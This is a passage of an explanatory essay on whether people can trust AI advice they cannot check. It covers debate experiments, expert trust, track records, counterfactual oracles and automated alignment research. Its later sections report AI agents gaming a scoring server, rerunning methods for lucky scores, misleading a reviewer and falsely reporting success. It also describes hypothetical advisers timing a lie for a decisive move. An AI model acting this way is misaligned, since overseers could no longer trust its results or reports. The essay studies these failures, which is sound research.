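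Comparing people whose first answers were the same is more informative. Among those who were wrong at first, 35% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41% after consultancy. Among those who were right at first, 11% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 44% after consultancy. The consultant corrected people about as often as the debates did but misled many more. These results fit the idea that people found the consultant persuasive whichever answer it defended, whereas every debate included someone defending the right answer. The consultant had to defend right and wrong answers equally often, so an adviser that is usually right would do better.

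The averages are also somewhat artificial because the groups were balanced. After the debates, 70% of people with the right general belief answered correctly, compared with 44% of those with the wrong one. If 80% of the public held the right belief and debates worked equally well on them, about 65% would answer correctly overall. People who started with the wrong belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but still did worse than a coin toss.

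People's confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. Carro and colleagues pooled everyone who had judged the same specific question before and after a debate, including people who later discussed it in groups. People in this pool were right 61.3% of the time. Those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% were that confident. Combining people's verdicts also helped. When the researchers formed groups of three afterwards and gave confident members' votes more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% after.

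Some caution is necessary because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts checked them. The questions also tested factual knowledge, so the results may not apply to advice that takes a long chain of reasoning to justify.

### When the judge is another model

AI companies can't hire people to judge millions of debates during training, so weaker AI models would probably do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with such judges. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. It also fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop may have been chance. The larger models still ended up far more accurate than the human judges, presumably because they had learned many of the facts in training, which also left them less to gain from a debate.

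*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for a way to predict when debate helps, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In debates, another copy of the stronger model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Neither copy had to argue against its own assessment, and the judge could see the whole problem. The researchers scored judges out of 100, giving right and wrong solutions equal weight, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

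| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Correct verdicts in debates where the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7 to 14 points, depending on the instructions | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1 point, not significant | 31% |
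| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | none | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two it wasn't, even though the stronger model solved more problems. The judges in those two pairs also tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which one matters more, and five pairs is a small sample. But the pattern makes sense, because a critic that can't spot mistakes any better than the judge has nothing useful to tell it.

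Where debate helped, it reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed 1% to 6% of verdicts and made no measurable difference to accuracy. Someone who can test a solution may therefore gain almost as much from asking one independent, more capable critic for a specific objection as from a full debate.

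Debate is less likely to succeed when the gap in ability between the judge and the systems it oversees is wider. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated that oversight through debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the gap in general ability is 400 rating points. The estimated rate was higher than for the three other games studied, but it drops further for stronger systems.

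### Training on the judge's verdicts

A judge's mistakes matter more during training, because the model can learn to exploit them, as happened with the human raters in Wen's experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers used the correct answers to measure what happened during training, but never showed them to the judge.

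When the model argued alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. When the same model also played a critic that attacked the solutions, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but avoiding the later decline is probably more valuable, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

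This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. The drawback of the limit is that some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

### True evidence chosen for its effect

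A debate can reach the correct verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. Plenty of true evidence shows that the bridge is unsafe, so the debater can present only the parts that hint at neglect.

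A system can mislead through its choice of which correct answer to give. Suppose a database has four faulty records, three in the first half and one in the second, and the task is to name any faulty record. A faulty record picked at random comes from the first half three times out of four, so its location hints at where most of the faults are. A system could give the opposite impression by naming the fault in the second half, and its answer would be just as correct.

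Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a debate in which the first debater reports a probability at each step and the second can challenge reports that are clearly wrong. The first debater can shift every report slightly in one direction without losing. Each shift reveals very little, but over many steps the shifts can add up to a clear message. Letting the second debater also challenge the average of the last 100 reports would expose steady shifts about a tenth as large, but it would give the judge more work.

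Their work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't measure whether people come away with false beliefs. But it does identify a limit on what winning a debate can establish. The opponent in the bridge debate gets no reward for pointing out that the maintenance was fine, and so may have left the judge's impression of it unchallenged.

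## Deciding whether to follow advice that cannot be checked

Someone who can't check advice can still judge whether the adviser deserves trust and how much harm a mistake would do. People make these judgments whenever they take a prescribed drug or board a plane, usually without thinking. Philosophers have asked whether such trust is rational, and economists have studied what happens when the adviser profits from the customer's ignorance.

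### Believing an expert without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that nobody can live by a traditional view of rationality, on which people should think for themselves and believe only what their own evidence supports. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, but he had no evidence of his own for either belief. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them.

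Hardwig proposed that a person can have good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think someone else has good reasons for it. A patient who knows that a cardiologist has spent years studying hearts can rationally accept the diagnosis, even if the patient couldn't understand the test results. Patients who insisted on diagnosing themselves would usually end up with worse beliefs. He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

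Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many wouldn't have known how their colleagues got a particular number in the paper.

Hardwig thought the patient has evidence about the cardiologist but none about the heart. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against this "no-evidence thesis". The disagreement matters for theories of knowledge, but the patient has a good reason to follow the advice either way.

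Hardwig's exceptions matter more in practice. A layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering up for colleagues. These suspicions carry more weight with a layperson than with another expert, who can test the argument whatever the motive behind it. The hostile chess oracle that Miller and colleagues imagined falls under these exceptions. Its far greater knowledge of chess gives the player no reason to believe it.

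### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

When experts disagree and a layperson can't tell which of them is better, Hardwig saw no rational way to choose. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was a little more hopeful. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what other experts think of each one's competence, including formal qualifications
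- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true or how well they support the conclusion. But the novice may notice that one of two experts answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman counts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much. Such answers are an even weaker sign in a language model, which answers almost everything quickly and smoothly.

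Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the difference may come from which drugs the companies chose to study, but knowing who funded a report is still useful, even to a reader who knows nothing else about it.

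Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence, because a novice can often confirm later an answer that only an expert could have given earlier. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people can't judge it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, even someone who knows no astronomy can infer that the astronomer has expertise. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses one medicine from all those available.

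These methods often fail. A juror, for example, can't look up the records of two expert witnesses during a trial. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, or when the novice doesn't know which are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether novices can settle conflicts between experts at all.

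People also judge advice by the kind of adviser it comes from. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people the same advice labelled as coming from an AI or from other humans, and told everyone that the source was 80% accurate. Most people expected AI to be better at identifying the period of a painting, and they changed their answers more often when the label said AI. For recognising sarcasm, 80% expected humans to be better, and people responded more to advice labelled as human. Relying on such expectations is reasonable when people know nothing else about an adviser, but these participants had been told how accurate it was.

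### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Track records help only if a novice can recognise success. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if an average adult can recognise success in it. For example, most adults can see whether a repaired car starts or an axe hits the target. In a *subtle* field, only an expert can tell good work from bad. Nguyen admits that he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

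A subtle field may still be linked to an obvious one. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors produce power. Nguyen calls a field with neither an obvious test nor such a link a *cognitive island*. He thinks morality and art are likely examples. High finance before the mortgage crash may have been close to one, because outsiders found it hard to check.

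People on a cognitive island can only use their own judgement to choose whom to trust. Someone with good moral sense may pick a good adviser and improve, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick a bad one and get worse. Nguyen calls this decline a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen even to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

Chess is an obvious field at the level of whole games, because a beginner who can't judge the quiet move can still see that the engine beats everyone. The advice Wentworth wanted about his fridge is closer to an island, because he would have to use the values he was unsure about to decide whether the adviser had understood them.

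### What a perfect record proves

Suppose an adviser has answered 100 questions, all correctly. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a simple rule for such cases. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*. They wanted surgeons to remember this when a report of a new technique listed no complications.

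The rule follows from a short calculation. If the adviser is wrong 3% of the time, the chance of 100 right answers in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. An error rate above 3% would produce that record less than one time in 20. After 1,000 right answers, the limit falls to 0.3%. The rule is meant for more than 30 cases. After ten right answers, the exact limit is 26%.

The calculation assumes that mistakes occur independently and that the next question resembles the earlier ones. A chess engine's perfect record in endings with few pieces is weak evidence of how good its advice will be in a crowded middlegame. The assumptions fail more seriously if the adviser chooses when to be wrong.

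Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that an adviser is honest and a 20% chance that it is waiting for an important decision to mislead them. Both kinds of adviser would answer the first 100 questions correctly, so after the 100th the chance of honesty is still 80%. This record almost rules out a merely careless adviser, because one that is wrong 10% of the time would have only about one chance in 38,000 of answering all 100 correctly. But a liar can be honest for half a game, as one was in the first match that Zane organised.

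A track record is better evidence if the adviser couldn't tell which questions were tests, because then it couldn't answer the tests honestly and lie only about real decisions. But important decisions are often easy to recognise, and a capable adviser may recognise them sooner than the person does.

### A few moves decide the game

A study of cheating at chess shows that some decisions can matter much more than others. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had Stockfish play against itself at a rating of 1500, roughly the level of a person past the beginner stage. A much stronger version, rated 3190, could choose a few of White's moves. Each average in the table comes from a million games, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Without help, White averaged about 0.51.

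| Moves supplied to White | At random moments | When the immediate gain was large | When waiting looked no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |

In the third column, the helper stepped in when its move would improve White's expected result by more than a fixed threshold. The best threshold was about 0.2 points when the helper had one move to give. The last column comes from a method that also estimated how much the helper could gain by saving its move for later.

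One strong move at a random moment made almost no difference, and even five raised the average only to 0.585, less than one well-timed move did. A well-timed move would probably help people less, because human players of this strength are worse at winning from good positions. Keren estimates that it would raise their average to about 0.63.

Keren measured help, not sabotage, so the results don't show how much harm a single bad move would do. But when a good move would gain a lot, a poor move often wastes that chance. Suppose an adviser gives good advice on 39 moves of a 40-move game and bad advice on the decisive one. Its error rate is 2.5%, below the limit that 100 right answers would establish, so a player who looked only at the error rate would think the adviser excellent.

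A person judging such an adviser would want its record on decisive moves, but there are few of these, and a novice may not know which moves were decisive.

### When the adviser profits from ignorance

Economists call a service that customers can't judge a *credence good*. Car repairs and medical care are typical examples. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts them with clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. Buyers of a credence good may see whether their problem has gone away, but they can't tell whether they got the treatment they needed, and sometimes not even which treatment they got.

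A mechanic can exploit this in three ways. *Overtreatment* means replacing more parts than necessary, *undertreatment* means doing too little to fix the car, and *overcharging* means billing for work that nobody did. In one survey that Dulleck and colleagues mention, more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations.

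A laboratory experiment with 936 participants tested possible remedies. Sellers set a price for a minor and a major treatment. Buyers saw the prices and decided whether to deal with a seller, without knowing which treatment they needed. The seller then learned what the buyer needed, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices. A buyer who needed the major treatment and got the minor one received nothing of value but still had to pay.

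The researchers switched four conditions on and off, which made 16 versions of the market:

- *Liability* required sellers to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- *Verifiability* let buyers see which treatment they had received, so sellers had to charge the right price for it.
- *Reputation* let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- *Competition* let buyers choose among several sellers.

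In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough to make the market efficient. Suppose a minor repair costs the mechanic $20 and a major one $60. If the mechanic charges $50 and $90, the profit is $30 either way. When the customer can see which repair was done, the mechanic has nothing to gain from choosing the wrong one.

Liability made a large difference in the experiment, but verifiability made little or none, and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too little.

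The participants were people playing for money in a simplified market, so the results don't transfer directly to AI, but they suggest that it matters who bears the loss when advice fails. A customer has more reason to trust a seller who has to pay for a repair that doesn't work. But liability doesn't prevent overtreatment or overcharging, and it requires someone to establish that the advice failed, which is easy when a car won't start but hard with a diet or an investment.

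### An oracle with no reason to manipulate

Developers can also try to remove an AI adviser's motive for misleading people. An adviser rewarded for accurate predictions has such a motive if its predictions influence what happens. Suppose a company would earn 6 million if nobody made a prediction. If the adviser publishes one, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70% of what it would have earned plus 60% of the prediction. A prediction of 6 million leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 million, so it is wrong. A prediction of 10.5 million leads to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 million, so the adviser gets its best score by publishing a number that changes the result.

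The formula comes from an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Their solution is a *counterfactual oracle*, which gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. This is an *erasure*.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
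4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

If *F* is the true outcome and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward after an erasure can be −(*F* − *o*)². Like the squared penalty for forecasts, this makes an honest estimate the best answer. Since only erasures count, that estimate is the expected value of *F* when nobody reads the prediction. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

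Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Its error fell to zero when its predictions were erased, but its published predictions stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits. For the company above, the network would learn to predict 6, and the company would earn 7.8 once that prediction was published.

Whether such an answer is useful depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that stop being true once someone acts on them. They need a warning about what will happen if nobody hears it. The paper also describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's planning.

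The design also requires an automatic scoring system that can measure the outcome and resist tampering. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after erasing the oracle's answer. They also mustn't then put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's prediction might account for the second's effect on the outcome.

In principle, a chess player could have a counterfactual oracle too. Whenever the system hid a recommendation, a program could play the rest of the game and reward the oracle for the result. The oracle would then have no incentive to flatter or deceive the player. But it would recommend moves that suit the program, and a beginner might not be able to follow them up. The beginner would still have to trust that the builders had set up the rewards correctly.

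Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle's answers. A *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses from a short list of answers that its users consider safe, such as yes and no. For example, it can recommend one of several research projects. To reward it properly, the users fund that project and another chosen at random, then judge how much better the recommended one did. Restricting answers is less secure when there are several oracles. Two oracles with 32 possible answers each can together send 1,024 different messages, and some combinations may be dangerous even if each answer is safe on its own.

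### When advisers agree

A person who doubts one adviser may ask another. Agreement between two advisers, like agreement between a person and an AI, is strong evidence if their mistakes are unrelated. If two such advisers are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they are right 90% of the time when they agree. If a third such adviser also agrees, the figure is 96%.

The calculation changes completely if the second adviser copies the first. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Every follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a thousand of them adds nothing to hearing from the guru. The evidence from a second adviser's agreement depends on this ratio:

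P(second agrees, if the first is right) ÷ P(second agrees, if the first is wrong)

For the two unrelated advisers, the ratio is 75% ÷ 25% = 3, so agreement triples the odds that the answer is right. For a follower, it is 100% ÷ 100% = 1, so the odds don't change. Agreement also adds nothing if the second adviser goes along with the first only 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong.

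AI advisers that learned from the same data may fall in between. Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time, with both right on 70% of questions, both wrong on 20%, and the two disagreeing on 10%. When they agree, they are right 70 times out of 90, or 78% of the time, which is barely better than asking one of them. Two chess engines trained on the same evaluations could both misjudge the quiet move for the same reason.

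The philosopher John Pollock thought it reasonable to treat two experts' opinions as independent until there is evidence that they are not. Goldman replied that independence is a poor starting assumption because people in the same field often take their ideas from the same third person. His argument seems even stronger for AI models, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

A person who counts agreement as evidence needs some reason to think the second adviser would have noticed if the first had been wrong. An eyewitness who stood on the other side of the street might have noticed, and so might a critic who looked for objections to the first adviser's reasoning. Having such a reason matters more than the number of advisers. Goldman wouldn't tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists' opinions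 depend more on a few leaders.

Disagreement between advisers is a reason to be careful, but similar advisers rarely disagree. In the example with shared mistakes, the two models disagree on only 10% of the questions, although each is wrong on 25%.

### How sure is sure enough

After weighing all this, a person still has to decide. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is good, *G* what they gain by following good advice, and *L* what they lose by following bad advice, both compared with ignoring it. Following the advice pays on average if

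*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, which means *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose an AI advises a small firm to change its supplier. If the advice is good, the firm gains $10,000, and if it is bad, the firm loses $40,000. The threshold for following the advice is a 40/(10 + 40), or 80%, chance that it is good. An owner who thinks the advice is 75% likely to be good would expect to lose $2,500 on average by following it. At 85%, the owner would expect to gain $2,500.

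The owner can also use the rule to work out how much to pay an expert who can settle the question. At 75%, without an expert, the owner would ignore the advice and gain nothing. With a perfect expert, the owner would follow the advice only when it was good, gaining $7,500 on average, so the expert is worth up to that much. At 85%, the expert would raise the average gain from $2,500 to $8,500 and is worth up to $6,000.

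High stakes require more evidence than most track records can provide. If an adviser is wrong 3% of the time, following its advice is worthwhile on average as long as the possible loss is less than about 32 times the possible gain. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the advice has to be right 99.9% of the time. By Eypasch's rule, showing that would take about 3,000 right answers with no mistakes. A person who couldn't recover from the loss should require even more certainty, because the average outcome is a poor guide in that case.

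The rule treats *p* and *L* as independent, but they are connected when an adviser chooses when to lie, because it will lie when it has the most to gain. An owner who has followed small recommendations successfully for a year shouldn't assume the same *p* for a decision that could bankrupt the firm.

### Following an adviser who is probably hostile

Sometimes it makes sense to follow an adviser that probably wants you to fail. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which a player may open only one of *N* doors, one of which hides a prize. An oracle knows where the prize is and recommends a door, but the player can't evaluate the recommendation. The researchers conclude that the player should follow it if the chance that the oracle is friendly is greater than 1/*N*.

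The decision rule gives the same answer. Without advice, the player picks a door at random and wins with probability 1/*N*. A friendly oracle makes winning certain, so following it raises the chance of winning by 1 − 1/*N*. A hostile oracle makes losing certain, so following it lowers the chance of winning by 1/*N*. The gain and loss add up to 1, so the player should follow the advice if the probability that the oracle is friendly is above 1/*N*. With ten doors, a player should follow an oracle that has a 15% chance of being friendly, even though it is probably hostile.

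If the chance of a friendly oracle is below 1/*N*, the player might do better by avoiding the recommended door. With two doors and a 40% chance of a friendly oracle, opening the other door would win 60% of the time. But a hostile oracle that expected this could sometimes point to the prize. If it did so just often enough, every door would be equally likely to hide the prize, and the advice would be useless.

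Miller and colleagues' other example is a chess player in a nearly hopeless position. Suppose the player would win 2% of such games alone, 50% with a friendly oracle and none with a hostile one. Good advice raises the chance of winning by 48 percentage points and bad advice lowers it by 2, so following the oracle helps if the probability that it is friendly is above 2/50, or 4%. If that probability is 10%, following the oracle raises the player's chance of winning from 2% to 5%.

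Such cases reveal little about how people should judge advice, because the player follows it blindly. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the player's estimated chance of winning during their proposed experiment. Another solution is to use a version of Go in which players try to maximise their final score, so that bad advice can always make things worse. Bad advice can usually make things worse outside games too. A patient with little hope of recovery may feel free to try anything an AI suggests, but can still lose money, comfort and remaining time.

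### Small first steps

Following advice on a small scale first doesn't, by itself, reduce how sure the firm needs to be that the advice is right. If the firm buys only a tenth of its goods from the new supplier, it stands to gain $1,000 or lose $4,000, so it still needs to be 80% sure.

A small step helps because it gives the firm information before it commits. Suppose the first order shows whether the supplier is good, and the firm buys everything there only if it is. The firm now stands to gain $10,000 or lose $4,000, so the threshold falls to 4/14, or 29%. If the owner thinks the advice is 70% likely to be good, changing supplier all at once would lose $5,000 on average, while starting with a small order would gain $5,800.

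A small trial works only if bad advice fails it. An adviser who wanted to harm the firm could recommend a supplier that handles small orders well and large ones badly. The firm would gain $1,000 from the trial and then lose $36,000. With the same 70% chance of good advice, it would lose $3,500 on average. The trap in Miller and colleagues' two-door game works the same way. Some decisions, such as whether to remove a supporting wall, also have no small version to try first.

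Being able to reverse a decision directly reduces the loss if the advice is wrong. If a cancellation clause would save the firm $30,000 of the $40,000, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%, even if the firm learns nothing from the trial period. But the firm has to notice the problem before the clause expires. Similarly, a chess player who distrusts an adviser has more reason to refuse a pawn move than a knight move, because a pawn can never move back, while a knight can usually return to its old square with some loss of time.

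### Following only advice one understands

A cautious person might follow only advice they understand. Miller and colleagues thought this might be the best strategy for their chess player, and that such a result would suggest that comprehensibility is the key to dealing with much more capable oracles.

The strategy can mean missing out on a better result even when the adviser is friendly, because the best advice may look strange to the person who receives it. Suppose the firm's owner could instead renegotiate with the current supplier, a plan the owner fully understands and that is certain to gain $6,000. Changing supplier would then be $4,000 better than renegotiating if the advice is good and $46,000 worse if it is bad, so the decision rule's threshold rises from 80% to 92%. But if the adviser's recommendation is 99% likely to be good, changing supplier gains $9,500 on average, and an owner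 who insists on the familiar plan gives up an average of $3,500.

A person can also understand a plan without checking it, as the overreliance experiments showed. Miller and colleagues imagine a player designing a bridge in a simulation with advice from a hostile oracle. The oracle recommends changes that the player understands and likes, but one contains a hidden flaw. A player who followed only advice they understood would reject the strangest plans but still accept the flawed change.

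## Asking AI how to make AI safe

Yudkowsky suggested the games with lying advisers as a model of researchers asking a capable AI how to make the next one safe. This goal is *alignment*, which means that a system does what its developers intend even when they can't watch it. The main reason to ask, given by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is that human researchers are scarce and slow, so safety work will fall behind if AI speeds up only the work of making models more capable.

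Suppose a company wants its next model not to lie to users and asks its current model how to achieve this. The answer might make five claims:

1. A new training method reduced lying on a standard test from 30% of answers to 10%.
2. The attached program carries out this method.
3. A theorem shows that the training always settles on a stable result.
4. The test measures lying, and not something that merely resembles it.
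5. The next model will be honest too, even about matters the test doesn't cover.

The company can rerun the test, inspect the program and give the theorem to a proof checker. But the fourth claim depends on an argument, and the fifth is about a system that nobody has built. If either is false, the company could confirm the other three and still end up with a model that lies.

### Measured results

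In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asked AI agents how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. People may face the same problem when they train AI that knows more than they do. Anthropic could measure how well each method worked. The score was how much the method closed the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach if trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 90% with correct answers, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.5.

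Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

The agents also cheated. They couldn't see the answer key, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They could work out the correct answer to a question by changing their prediction for it and seeing whether the score rose or fell. They also trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score best. On programming questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

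Rerunning the same test might not expose this kind of cheating, so Wen and colleagues tried the methods on new data. The best method, found using data on which chatbot answers people prefer, also worked for mathematics and programming. Another worked for mathematics but failed for programming. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set it up badly. Either way, a company that wants to use such a method has to test it again on its own model.

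In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, the agents tried to improve the scores on several tests, while the researchers kept another test hidden from the start to check the results on new data. The leading method improved the score on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

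For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, though the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents also tried about 150 methods per fault, which inflates their best score. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high.

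The requirement that a method mustn't damage the model's other abilities was also looser than it sounds. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But the instruction-following test had only 200 questions, so a method could lose around 11 points and still pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anyone deciding whether to use these methods would want to know the size of these drops as well as the fact that the methods passed.

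### Code and mathematics

Chen's agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to describe its method before seeing any results, and couldn't change the description afterwards. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions, and another compared the code with the description. After each run, a third read the agents' full records, including their reasoning.

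That last monitor found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent reran a method to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. A few cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 cases produced a method that the researchers reported.

This is encouraging, but the 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. If it caught half, the true rate was about 5%. The monitors that approved the code also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have missed the same things as the agents. Chen and colleagues add that their agents didn't try hard to avoid detection, but that an AI pursuing a high score more aggressively might.

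Lean can confirm the theorem, but the company still has to decide whether it applies. A correct proof about a simplified model of training may be irrelevant to the training the company actually does.

### Arguments and predictions

The fourth and fifth claims worry researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could produce convincing but badly wrong safety research without intending to deceive. They borrow the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear standards of success, and *fuzzy* tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies, which don't. People are good at judging some fuzzy tasks, such as whether a picture shows a bus, but make systematic mistakes on others.

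In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because the direct test of the fifth claim is to put the new model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does.

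Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to find AI's mistakes harder to spot than human ones. One reason is that training on human approval favours mistakes that people overlook, as in Wen's earlier experiment with raters. AI may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals as "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can recognise the test from the file name.

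Correct papers can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a company initially sees a 50% chance that its new model has a hidden harmful goal. Each of ten papers had a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 50% chance if it is dangerous. If all ten results are reassuring and independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.3%. Now suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a dangerous model is as likely as a safe one to get reassuring results. The same ten papers then leave a 17% chance that the model is dangerous.

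The paper reports no experiment of its own, but it cites developers' tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes like these are fairly easy to catch at present, but they worry about what happens on tasks without an answer key.

### How much of the research AI already does

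Outsiders have closely examined the inner workings of a leading AI company once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November 2026 it concluded that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant.

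Other measures gave larger numbers. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Anthropic had also reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated from this that researchers' total output had more than doubled, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

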